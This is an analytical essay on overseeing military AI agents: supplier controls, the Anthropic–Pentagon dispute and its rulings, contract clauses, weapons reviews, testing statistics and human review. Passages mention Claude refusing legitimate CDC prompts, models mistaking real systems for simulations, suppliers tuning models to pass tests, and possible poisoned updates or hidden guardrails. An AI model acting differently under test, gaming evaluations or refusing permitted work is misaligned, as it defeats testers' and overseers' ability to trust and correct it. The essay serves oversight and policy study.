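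| Means of control | Can the supplier see a breach on a classified network? | What could it do about one? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | No, unless a customer, contractor or journalist reveals it | Complain, or decline future business |
| Contract clause | Only if the contract gives it a right to reports or inspections | Use the contract's remedies, such as ending the agreement |
| Training and refusals | No; the model may refuse a request without the supplier ever knowing | Nothing after delivery, though a refusal may block the request itself |
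| Hosting | Yes, if it runs the servers and may read the traffic; otherwise no | Cut off access if it runs the servers; otherwise nothing |
| Updates | No | Withhold the next version or train it differently, while the old one keeps working |

A usage policy binds a customer only through an agreement. Anthropic's policy reached the US armed forces largely through the contractors whose platforms included Claude. The court found the policy "purely contractual" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

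Of these controls, only refusals can work at the moment of use without the supplier's involvement. But a model's refusals can depend only on the information it has. If an officer asks the river-crossing agent to rank trucks by how likely they are to carry weapons, the model may have no information about whether the list will go to an analyst or to an armed drone. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A commander in the middle of an operation would be much less willing to wait for a fix.

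The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. These tests should reveal whether the model refuses common tasks, but rare or deliberately hidden behaviour would be harder to find. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports that at a July hearing the government raised the possibility of undisclosed guardrails.

The risk scores may be the most useful part of this arrangement for oversight. An inspector inside the department could use them to find prompts worth reading, without giving the supplier access to anything secret. This would only work if someone had the job of reading the scores.

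### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic's terms for defence work were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department evidently found these terms acceptable at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

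In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts.

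A sensitive operation abroad made the dispute worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Media reports linked the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use.

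On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implies that the company is a danger, which is hard to reconcile with the second threat's implication that it is indispensable.

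Amodei refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the latest contract language made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already said that the military wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Both sides claimed to want roughly the same outcome but could not agree on the contract wording. The wording mattered because a written prohibition would still bind the department if its policy, or its lawyers' reading of the law, later changed.

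On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two statutes. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), this was the first such designation of an American company. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract draft and said "we are very close here". Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

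### Two statutes, two results

The courts differed from the start. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation under the other statute. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war, in reasoning quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

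On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

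By then the government had changed its account of the danger. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Once it was clear that the company had no access to deployed models, the government cited the risk that Anthropic would "poison" a future version instead. Lin replied that many suppliers could tamper with an update. She also found that Michael had written the risk assessment himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. A negotiator who has just failed to get a concession is poorly placed to judge whether the other side threatens national security.

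The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one on 25 September. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition of risk. The majority read the act as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever that person's motives. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch, but the judges replied that it shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department can't keep using an old version for ever.

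The majority had a reasonable point about updates, since a model that cannot change today may still leave its user dependent on whoever trains the next one. But this is true of every AI supplier, so the argument gives the department wide discretion over which ones to exclude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" in this statute meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and did not cover a contractor honestly enforcing its stated restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

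Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing speech, while the appeals court concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. If the appeals court is right, a supplier may argue freely for limits in public but takes a serious risk by insisting on them in a contract.

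On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court. In its petition, it objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, which is suggestive but limited evidence. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns of greater uncertainty for other contractors.

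### Who should decide what is allowed

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael's position is that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI. There are good reasons for this. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a supplier could set foolish limits as easily as wise ones. A military that buys from four companies might also have to keep track of four sets of prohibitions. A commander should not have to phone a company during an attack to ask whether an exception applies.

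But the government's right to decide how to fight does not oblige any particular company to sell it the tools. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Anthropic argued at the May hearing that a government that dislikes the terms can choose not to buy. The disagreement was therefore narrower than either side's public statements suggested, and concerned whether the government may go beyond taking its business elsewhere and exclude a supplier as a security risk.

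The supplier's case is strongest when its limit concerns reliability. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Similarly, a crane's manufacturer states how much it can lift, while the builder decides what to build. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early AI targeting effort, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). He had been less sympathetic in 2018, when Google left Project Maven after its employees protested.

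A supplier that considers its model unready for a use should specify the test results that would change its mind. The department could then run the tests, and the two could argue about evidence instead of principles.

The surveillance limit is harder to defend in this way. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. But it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but it is a reason for Congress to change the law, and a company's contract is at best a stopgap until then.

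An "all lawful uses" clause also has a weakness, because it protects people only as well as the law does at the time. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is still in a directive that the department can rewrite. A supplier that relies on the directive accepts in advance whatever the next version allows, whereas a prohibition in the contract lasts as long as the contract.

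### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all had Pentagon contracts, and Fortune reported that Anthropic was the only one of the four not supplying the military's new internal network. Supplying the military was a considerable change for Google, which had pledged after the 2018 protests not to use AI in weaponry.

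OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though he may be biased because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. What such a layer can do depends mostly on where it runs and who reads its alerts. If OpenAI operates the servers and its own cleared staff can see the alerts, OpenAI could detect and block some misuse, which is more than Anthropic could do with Claude Gov. If the layer only records warnings inside the government's network, OpenAI has no more control than Anthropic had.

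Some OpenAI and Google employees did not share their employers' willingness and, in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### The "pattern of conduct" clause

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, turned the department's position into policy for all the national security agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum directs agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. They may terminate for convenience, which implies no fault, or for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform. Termination for default is far worse for the supplier, which may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement and explain the termination to future customers.

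One of those policies requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. Claude Gov seems to satisfy most of this requirement, since Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model. A usage policy with no technical enforcement doesn't obviously violate it either, because contract language alone cannot disable a system. The law firm nevertheless reads the memorandum as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If agencies read it the same way, a supplier that asks for the same restriction in several negotiations may already have shown a "pattern".

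The control clause rightly aims to prevent a foreign hacker or an angry executive from switching off an army's software. But it also prevents a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model from correcting it alone, so the department needs someone who can receive the warning and act on it at any hour.

### A limit that turns on the final decision

A limit that everybody accepts may still permit what its author hoped to prevent. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was asked about a strike that killed 120 children. Claude is embedded in the Pentagon's targeting platform, but Amodei did not know what part, if any, it had played in the strike. He said the strike would not have breached Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

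That is a fair reading of a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. It also makes plain how little such a ban covers. Suppose the brigade connects the river-crossing agent to its strike planners and, later, to an armed drone:

| What happens | Does a rule about the final decision forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The agent picks a truck and the drone attacks without anyone's approval | Yes |
| An officer studies the images for ten minutes and approves the attack | No |
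| An officer approves 200 targets in an eight-hour shift, at 2.4 minutes each | No |
| The agent leaves out an image showing that the truck is a bus, and an officer approves the attack | No |
| An officer approves an area and a time, and the drone chooses targets within them | Unclear |

The rule doesn't regulate the quality of the decision, and most of what can go wrong with a decision-support system happens before the decision. A ban on "mass surveillance" has a similar problem. An agency could run ten thousand searches on ten thousand Americans and describe each as an individual inquiry, unless the contract sets a threshold above which searches count as mass surveillance.

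A better clause would name steps that someone can check. Here is one, again with invented figures:

> No one may strike a target that the model helped to find unless a named officer has opened the original images, recorded the date of the newest one and written a reason for approval. Each quarter, an inspector from outside the operating command checks the strike log entries for 200 such strikes, picked at random. The inspector tells the supplier only how many entries fail. If more than four fail, the supplier may withhold new versions of the model until the command passes a later check.

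The inspector starts from the strike log because a strike with no entry should count as a failure. If officers skip a step in 5% of strikes, the inspector can expect about ten failures in 200, and the command has only about a 2.6% chance of passing with four or fewer. If they skip a step in 1% of strikes, the command will pass about 95% of the time. The supplier learns only one number, which reveals no secrets. An officer could still type the same reason every time, but an inspector reading 200 entries will probably notice.

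The department would probably reject the last sentence of the clause because it relies on the supplier's power over updates, which is what worried the majority on the appeals court. The department would be more likely to accept a version that lets a senior official outside the command suspend the model's use and still gives the supplier the number. The supplier could then use evidence instead of press reports to decide whether to renew the contract.

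Agencies are not well organised to learn which contract clauses work. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, along with 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, including lessons about contract terms on testing or data rights, and officials said their policies did not require it. Data rights matter for oversight because an inspector may be unable to use a supplier's records of what a system did if the government did not buy the right to use them.

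GAO did not choose the 13 cases to be representative, and the contracts predate the dispute with Anthropic. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. Until they do, contracting officers have no routine way to share a good testing clause with each other.

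## Testing and approving a system before use

A testing clause in a contract entitles an armed force to examine an agent, but the force's own staff must still run the tests and decide what the results justify. The steps are much the same as for a missile. Staff define the intended use, lawyers review it, engineers and then troops test the system, and a senior official rejects it or approves it with conditions. After a significant change, the system should go back to the lawyers and testers.

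Armed forces developed this sequence for equipment that stays roughly the same after delivery. An agent often changes, because suppliers update the model, engineers connect new tools and users make new kinds of requests.

### Defining the intended use

Lawyers and testers can judge a system only against a description of its intended use. For a missile, that description can be a list of targets, ranges and weather conditions. "Report military convoys" is a fair summary of the river-crossing agent's job, but an officer can also ask it, in ordinary words, to follow a man on a motorcycle, and it will probably try. The officer can therefore give it a task that nobody has tested it on, without any change to the software.

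A useful statement of intended use therefore lists the agent's forbidden tasks as well as its permitted tasks, tools, data sources, places and users. Engineers can block some forbidden tasks by withholding a tool. They can't easily stop an agent from steering a drone after a motorcycle if it can steer one after a truck, so the brigade has to rely partly on training its officers and reading the logs.

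### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, in some or all circumstances, of any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. More than 170 states are parties, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to conduct such reviews.

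*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the weapons review procedures of nine states: the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Switzerland, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Australia published a guide to its own reviews in 2024. The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews, but they review weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy. Governments usually keep the reviews secret, so a few more states may conduct them, and outsiders can rarely tell how thorough any of them are.

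Lawyers must first decide whether an agent requires review. A drone that selects its own targets clearly does. For software that only recommends targets, Buchan applies the term "means of warfare", which covers non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. This includes software that processes information for targeting, even if a person makes the final decision, but not software that helps a ship navigate. On this reading, a party to the Protocol would have to review the river-crossing agent. The United States might not, because it reviews only weapons and weapon systems, leaving much the same gap as Directive 3000.09.

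In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja favour avoiding this argument by having lawyers check any function that international law regulates, however the system is labelled. This approach seems better suited to agents, whose functions can change while the label stays the same.

The lawyers also need reliable evidence. Buchan points out that developers cannot always explain why an AI system acts as it does, so a good record of telling combatants from civilians may owe more to luck than to sound design. The training data may omit conditions that the system later encounters. An enemy may also alter a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. If engineers cannot show that a system is predictable and secure, reviewers may have to limit it to defensive use or stable surroundings, or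 require direct human control throughout. If those limits don't work, the system should not be used on the battlefield.

Much of the evidence may belong to the supplier. Goussac and Liivoja note that contracts and trade secrets can keep performance data from reviewers. This is another reason to settle data rights before signing a contract.

### Tests by engineers and tests by troops

In developmental tests, engineers check whether a system meets its specification, often one component at a time. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the whole system in realistic conditions, preferably with somebody playing the enemy.

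AI agents make testing harder. An agent that receives the same request twice may search different camera feeds in a different order, and a false note in its memory can affect its reports weeks later. Testers therefore have to vary the agent's history as well as the scene in front of it. They also have to word requests the way tired officers do, which rarely matches the supplier's manual.

American test policy was already weak on this point. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* covers a December 2025 GAO report, which found that the Pentagon's policies did not fully reflect several good practices, including involving testers early, testing repeatedly as a design develops and collecting users' views throughout. Of GAO's 13 recommendations, the Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for test plans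 to include agreements on how users would give continuing feedback.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose testers show the river-crossing agent 3,000 scenes of civilian traffic and it never reports a military convoy. Using the same method as for the stop command, the testers work out the false-alarm rate *p* at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

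They can then say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

That is a good result, but it still allows for about 10 false reports in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials cannot establish that. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630, and the testers would need roughly 4,750 trials in total to bring it back to 1 in 1,000, with no further failures. They also need a separate test for missed convoys, because an agent that never reported anything would pass this one.

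The trials must also be independent. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenes, each replayed 100 times with small changes, and the agent always gives the same answer to the same scene. The testers then have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%, nearly 100 times what it would be if all 3,000 were independent.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If all 3,000 scenes were in clear weather and a tenth of real use is in fog, the trials provide no direct evidence about that tenth. In every 10,000 uses, a 5% failure rate in fog would add 50 false reports to the 10 that the clear-weather trials could not rule out.

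The guarantee no longer applies after a model update, a new tool or new instructions, because the trials tested a different system. An updated model may well be better, and the old results are some reason to expect similar behaviour, but the 95% figure no longer follows from them.

At ten minutes each, 3,000 live trials take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour days, so a crew testing an agent that is updated monthly could not finish before the next update. A simulator can run the trials much faster, but the bound then applies only to behaviour in the simulator. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents mistook real systems for a simulation, and a model whose behaviour depends on whether it takes its surroundings to be real could pass a simulated test and still fail at the river. Some live trials are still needed, and 59 clean ones support a bound no tighter than 5%.

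### Approval, conditions and new reviews

The official who approves the agent (for American autonomous weapons, the senior officials named in Directive 3000.09) needs to know which version the testers used, under what conditions, and which faults remain. An approval for the river-crossing agent might cover one sector, road vehicles and one version of the model, require an officer to approve each report, and expire after 90 days. Engineers can enforce the sector and the expiry date in software, but the brigade needs to have an officer available at all hours to approve reports.

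Buchan argues that an existing system needs a new legal review after a "material" change. Shrinking a drone to save fuel would not qualify, but modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it can pursue attackers into theirs would. Someone could make a comparable change to an agent in minutes, for example by letting the river-crossing agent pass its reports directly to an armed drone. Article 36 allows a commander to conduct the review, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers would have the technical knowledge to judge AI in the field.

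Updates make it harder to decide when a review is needed, because they can change an agent's behaviour without changing its stated function. Someone has to test the update to find out whether the change is material enough to require a review, but that test might only be done as part of a review. Australia's guide extends legal review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life, whereas Buchan thinks continuous review is unnecessary.

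A workable compromise would be to run a short, fixed set of trials after every update and order a full review if the results get worse. Testers should keep some of the trials secret from the supplier, who may otherwise tune the model to pass them. Article 36, an advocacy group named after the provision, has also proposed that new evidence of harm should trigger a further review. This is useful because it applies even when the software has not changed.

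All this requires a record of what changed. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon software instruction, which took effect in September 2026, requires teams to record the AI models, versions and main datasets they use to write or test software. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. The same kind of record for the model inside a fielded agent would let a reviewer see at once that an approval no longer covered the model in use.

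### Fewer independent testers

The main independent check on American weapons testing is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress established in 1983. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop work that no statute required and to cut its staff, expecting to save $300 million a year and field weapons faster. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also shows a cut to 30, but from 89 positions, followed by an increase to 45 by January 2026.

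The recovery was uneven. The cyber team now has nine positions, down from ten, while the land warfare team has five, down from nineteen. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some removals were routine, because programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The larger gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a pathway for prototyping and fielding weapons within about five years without many of the usual steps. GAO found that the list included just 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning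 its own oversight*. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which may still test the other 95 or so. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and the office's staff told GAO they feared the services could use the rapid pathway to avoid testing requirements. The figures cover weapons of all kinds. GAO reported a risk but no confirmed case of a fielded weapon with an undetected fault. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will also confirm fewer of them.

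Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, writes that the office also removed all its public reports from its website, and that two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation. The watchdog group POGO has archived copies of earlier reports and oversight lists.

### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

The Pentagon has good reason to hurry with defences against drones. In January 2026 its inspector general issued an advisory titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth responded to the wider problem with a memo dated 28 September, which requires approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk.

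The department's release, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), sets out the main changes:

- Lawyers should generally finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- Security approval for tested software should take days or weeks instead of months.
- The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
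- Officials should use earlier approvals and test data to speed up "comparable decisions".
- They should grant interim or conditional approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- After 30 days without a decision, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

It is good administration to require an owner, a timeline and a route for appeals for every approval barrier, and to avoid repeating identical safety reviews, which frees testers for new work. The word "comparable" is looser, because a system that worked at a desert base may not work safely beside a civilian airport, even if the two settings are otherwise similar. The ten-day limit is reasonable for a familiar jammer but tight for a system that uses AI to decide which aircraft are hostile, although the ten days begin only once the lawyers have what they need.

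The incentives are more worrying than the deadlines. Officials who deny a request must explain themselves in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the counter-drone effort, and the release mentions no similar duty for approvals. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, has them record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Officials who have to defend only refusals have a reason to approve doubtful cases. A fairer form would have officials record both the risk of waiting and the risk of fielding the system for every request.

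The corrected version also removes a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular government lawyer. This may only reflect a change in who does the legal work, so it does not prove that the review was dropped. But supervised weapons that defend bases against incoming drones can be exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09, so the legal and safety reviews may be their only formal checks.

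The wider effort still includes evaluation. In November, five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment, according to *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026). But in June, before the memo, the Pentagon's inspector general had changed the subject of a planned inquiry. It was originally going to examine whether the services followed the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using these systems. Now titled *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), it concerns how well the systems work together.

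### The case for speed

Delaying a system can kill people. If it would save one life a month at the bases waiting for it, six people die during six months of paperwork who could have been saved, and nobody investigates their deaths as a failure of testing. Hegseth made the general argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

Whether more testing is worth the delay depends a good deal on how much staff have already tested the system. Suppose a system will be used 10,000 times, one failure in twenty kills somebody, and each month of delay leads to one death. A first month of testing lets engineers cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, which prevents 90 failures and saves four or five lives, while the delay leads to one death. Another three months cut the rate to 0.02%, which prevents eight failures and saves less than half a life,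 while the delay leads to three deaths. On these invented figures, the department should test for only the first month.

But nobody knows the starting rate until the first tests are over, so this is a poor argument for skipping them. The people killed may also be different, because delay endangers the troops on the base, while a failure may kill someone in the town next to it.

Immature technology, as well as testing, can delay a programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, which is a strong argument against the old system. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the rapid pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and a shorter approval process will not make that technology work sooner.

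Early use also reveals faults that no test range would. At 200 scenes a day, the river-crossing agent processes 3,000 in 15 days, in real weather and traffic. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the agent's errors the staff would notice. If they would notice every error, finding none in 3,000 scenes supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 1,000. If they would notice only half, the bound is about 1 in 500, and if they would notice none, the record supports no bound.

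### Checks that can wait

A check can wait until after fielding if a failure in the meantime would be visible, reversible and unlikely to hurt anyone. For an agent that contributes to strikes, the checks divide roughly as follows.

| Check | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | No | A later finding cannot undo an unlawful attack |
| Stop command and boundaries | No | Staff need them to contain every other fault |
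| Common errors in expected conditions | No | A few hundred trials will find most of them cheaply |
| Use by ordinary operators | Only the later refinements | Confusing screens and instructions cause errors from the first day |
| Rare errors | Partly | No affordable test finds them all, so limits on use have to make up the difference |
| A new place or season | Yes, if nobody acts on the output | Local data are better than a simulation |
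| Convenience and layout | Mostly | Users can report problems as they work |

The brigade should try the agent in a new place by running it in shadow mode. The agent watches the new crossing and writes reports, which go only to an analyst and never to the strike planners. The analyst compares them with an independent watch on the same road. This gives the brigade most of the benefit of early use, but it takes up an analyst's time and leaves the brigade without the agent's help for two weeks.

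Postponing a test also makes it harder to reject a system that fails. Once a brigade has reorganised its night shift around an agent, withdrawing the agent leaves the shift short-staffed, so the commander will want to keep it despite the fault. Interim approvals are among the better ideas in the counter-drone memo, but for this reason they need an expiry date that engineers build into the software. If the promised tests haven't happened by then, the agent stops, which gives the people who want it a reason to find testers.

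### Signs that approval has become a formality

None of these signs proves that a system is unsafe, but each is a reason to ask for the file:

- The department waives a review for the same system a second time.
- An approval relies on tests of an earlier model, or on an approval from a different site, and nobody has written down why the difference doesn't matter.
- The supplier's engineers operated the agent in every trial. The results then describe what experts can do with it on a good day.
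- A test report gives the number of trials but not the conditions, or counts replays of one scene as separate trials.
- Interim approvals pass their expiry dates and the system stays in use.
- Reviewers have refused nothing for months, although requests have increased and the number of reviewers has not.
- Testers learn about a model update from the people using it.

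## Giving the human reviewer a real decision

An officer's working conditions determine whether their check on the river-crossing agent's reports protects anyone. An officer who sees only the agent's conclusion, has two minutes to consider it and expects a reprimand for delaying it will approve nearly everything, yet the logs will show a human decision each time.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs at least one source of information that the agent did not choose or summarise. At the river crossing, this could be the raw video or a radio call to the nearest patrol. The reviewer also needs time to study it and the competence to interpret it. Ten minutes with an infrared image are little use to someone who has never learned to tell an army lorry from a civilian one. The reviewer must be able to stop the report by refusing it, without anyone else's consent and without damage to their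 career.

More of one condition can't make up for the lack of another. An expert with an hour to spare still won't spot a bus if the agent left out the image that shows it.

Protection for reviewers who refuse approval is probably the easiest condition to lose, because a commander can undermine it without abolishing it, simply by asking every morning why three reports were late and never asking about the ones approved in seconds. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo creates a similar imbalance between refusals and approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from the output and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. In the brigade, the strike planners waiting for a report should therefore not approve it.

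### Approving acts, approving plans and supervising

A person can approve each action, approve a plan, or let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The river-crossing agent probably needs all three, for different parts of its job.

| Form of oversight | Tasks it suits | At the river crossing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each act | Infrequent decisions that nobody can undo | Sending a report to the strike planners | The officer stops reading the requests |
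| Approving a plan | Long tasks made up of reversible steps | The night's search pattern | The agent departs from the plan |
| Supervising with power to stop | Fast tasks in which waiting costs more than a brief mistake | The drones' movements from minute to minute | Attention drifts, or the stop comes too late |

Requiring approval for every act uses up the reviewer's attention, though it looks like the safest option. Suppose the agent asks an officer for permission 400 times a night, and only six of the requests concern reports that could lead to a strike. By the 300th request, the officer is probably approving them without reading, whether they concern reports or camera movements. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". They suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and letting the agent present related actions together once it has finished a unit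 of work.

A plan saves the officer from most of those requests, but an agent is useful largely because it changes its plan as it learns. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers who oversee coding agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The brigade could instead list the changes that need new approval, such as following a person or leaving the sector, and have engineers block them until an officer approves.

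Supervision works only if there is enough time to correct a mistake before it causes harm. An officer can correct a drone that drifts away from the road over ten minutes. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) uses the example of C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, to show how little a person's presence may mean when the operator has only a brief moment to authorise fire.

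### Human control and human judgement

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop classifying systems by whether a person is in or on the loop, because the label depends on how one defines the task. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The terms also set no minimum standard, so a person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as in the loop.

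DiNapoli prefers the standard of "meaningful human control", a term the advocacy group Article 36 brought to the UN weapons talks in 2014. The United States has repeatedly rejected it in favour of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two standards can differ in practice because an officer may show excellent judgement in deciding to launch a weapon but have no control over what it does ten minutes later.

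States have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. DiNapoli compares four proposals. Those from Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control require that someone be able to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, instead requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. A weapon that nobody can recall could satisfy this proposal but not the other three.

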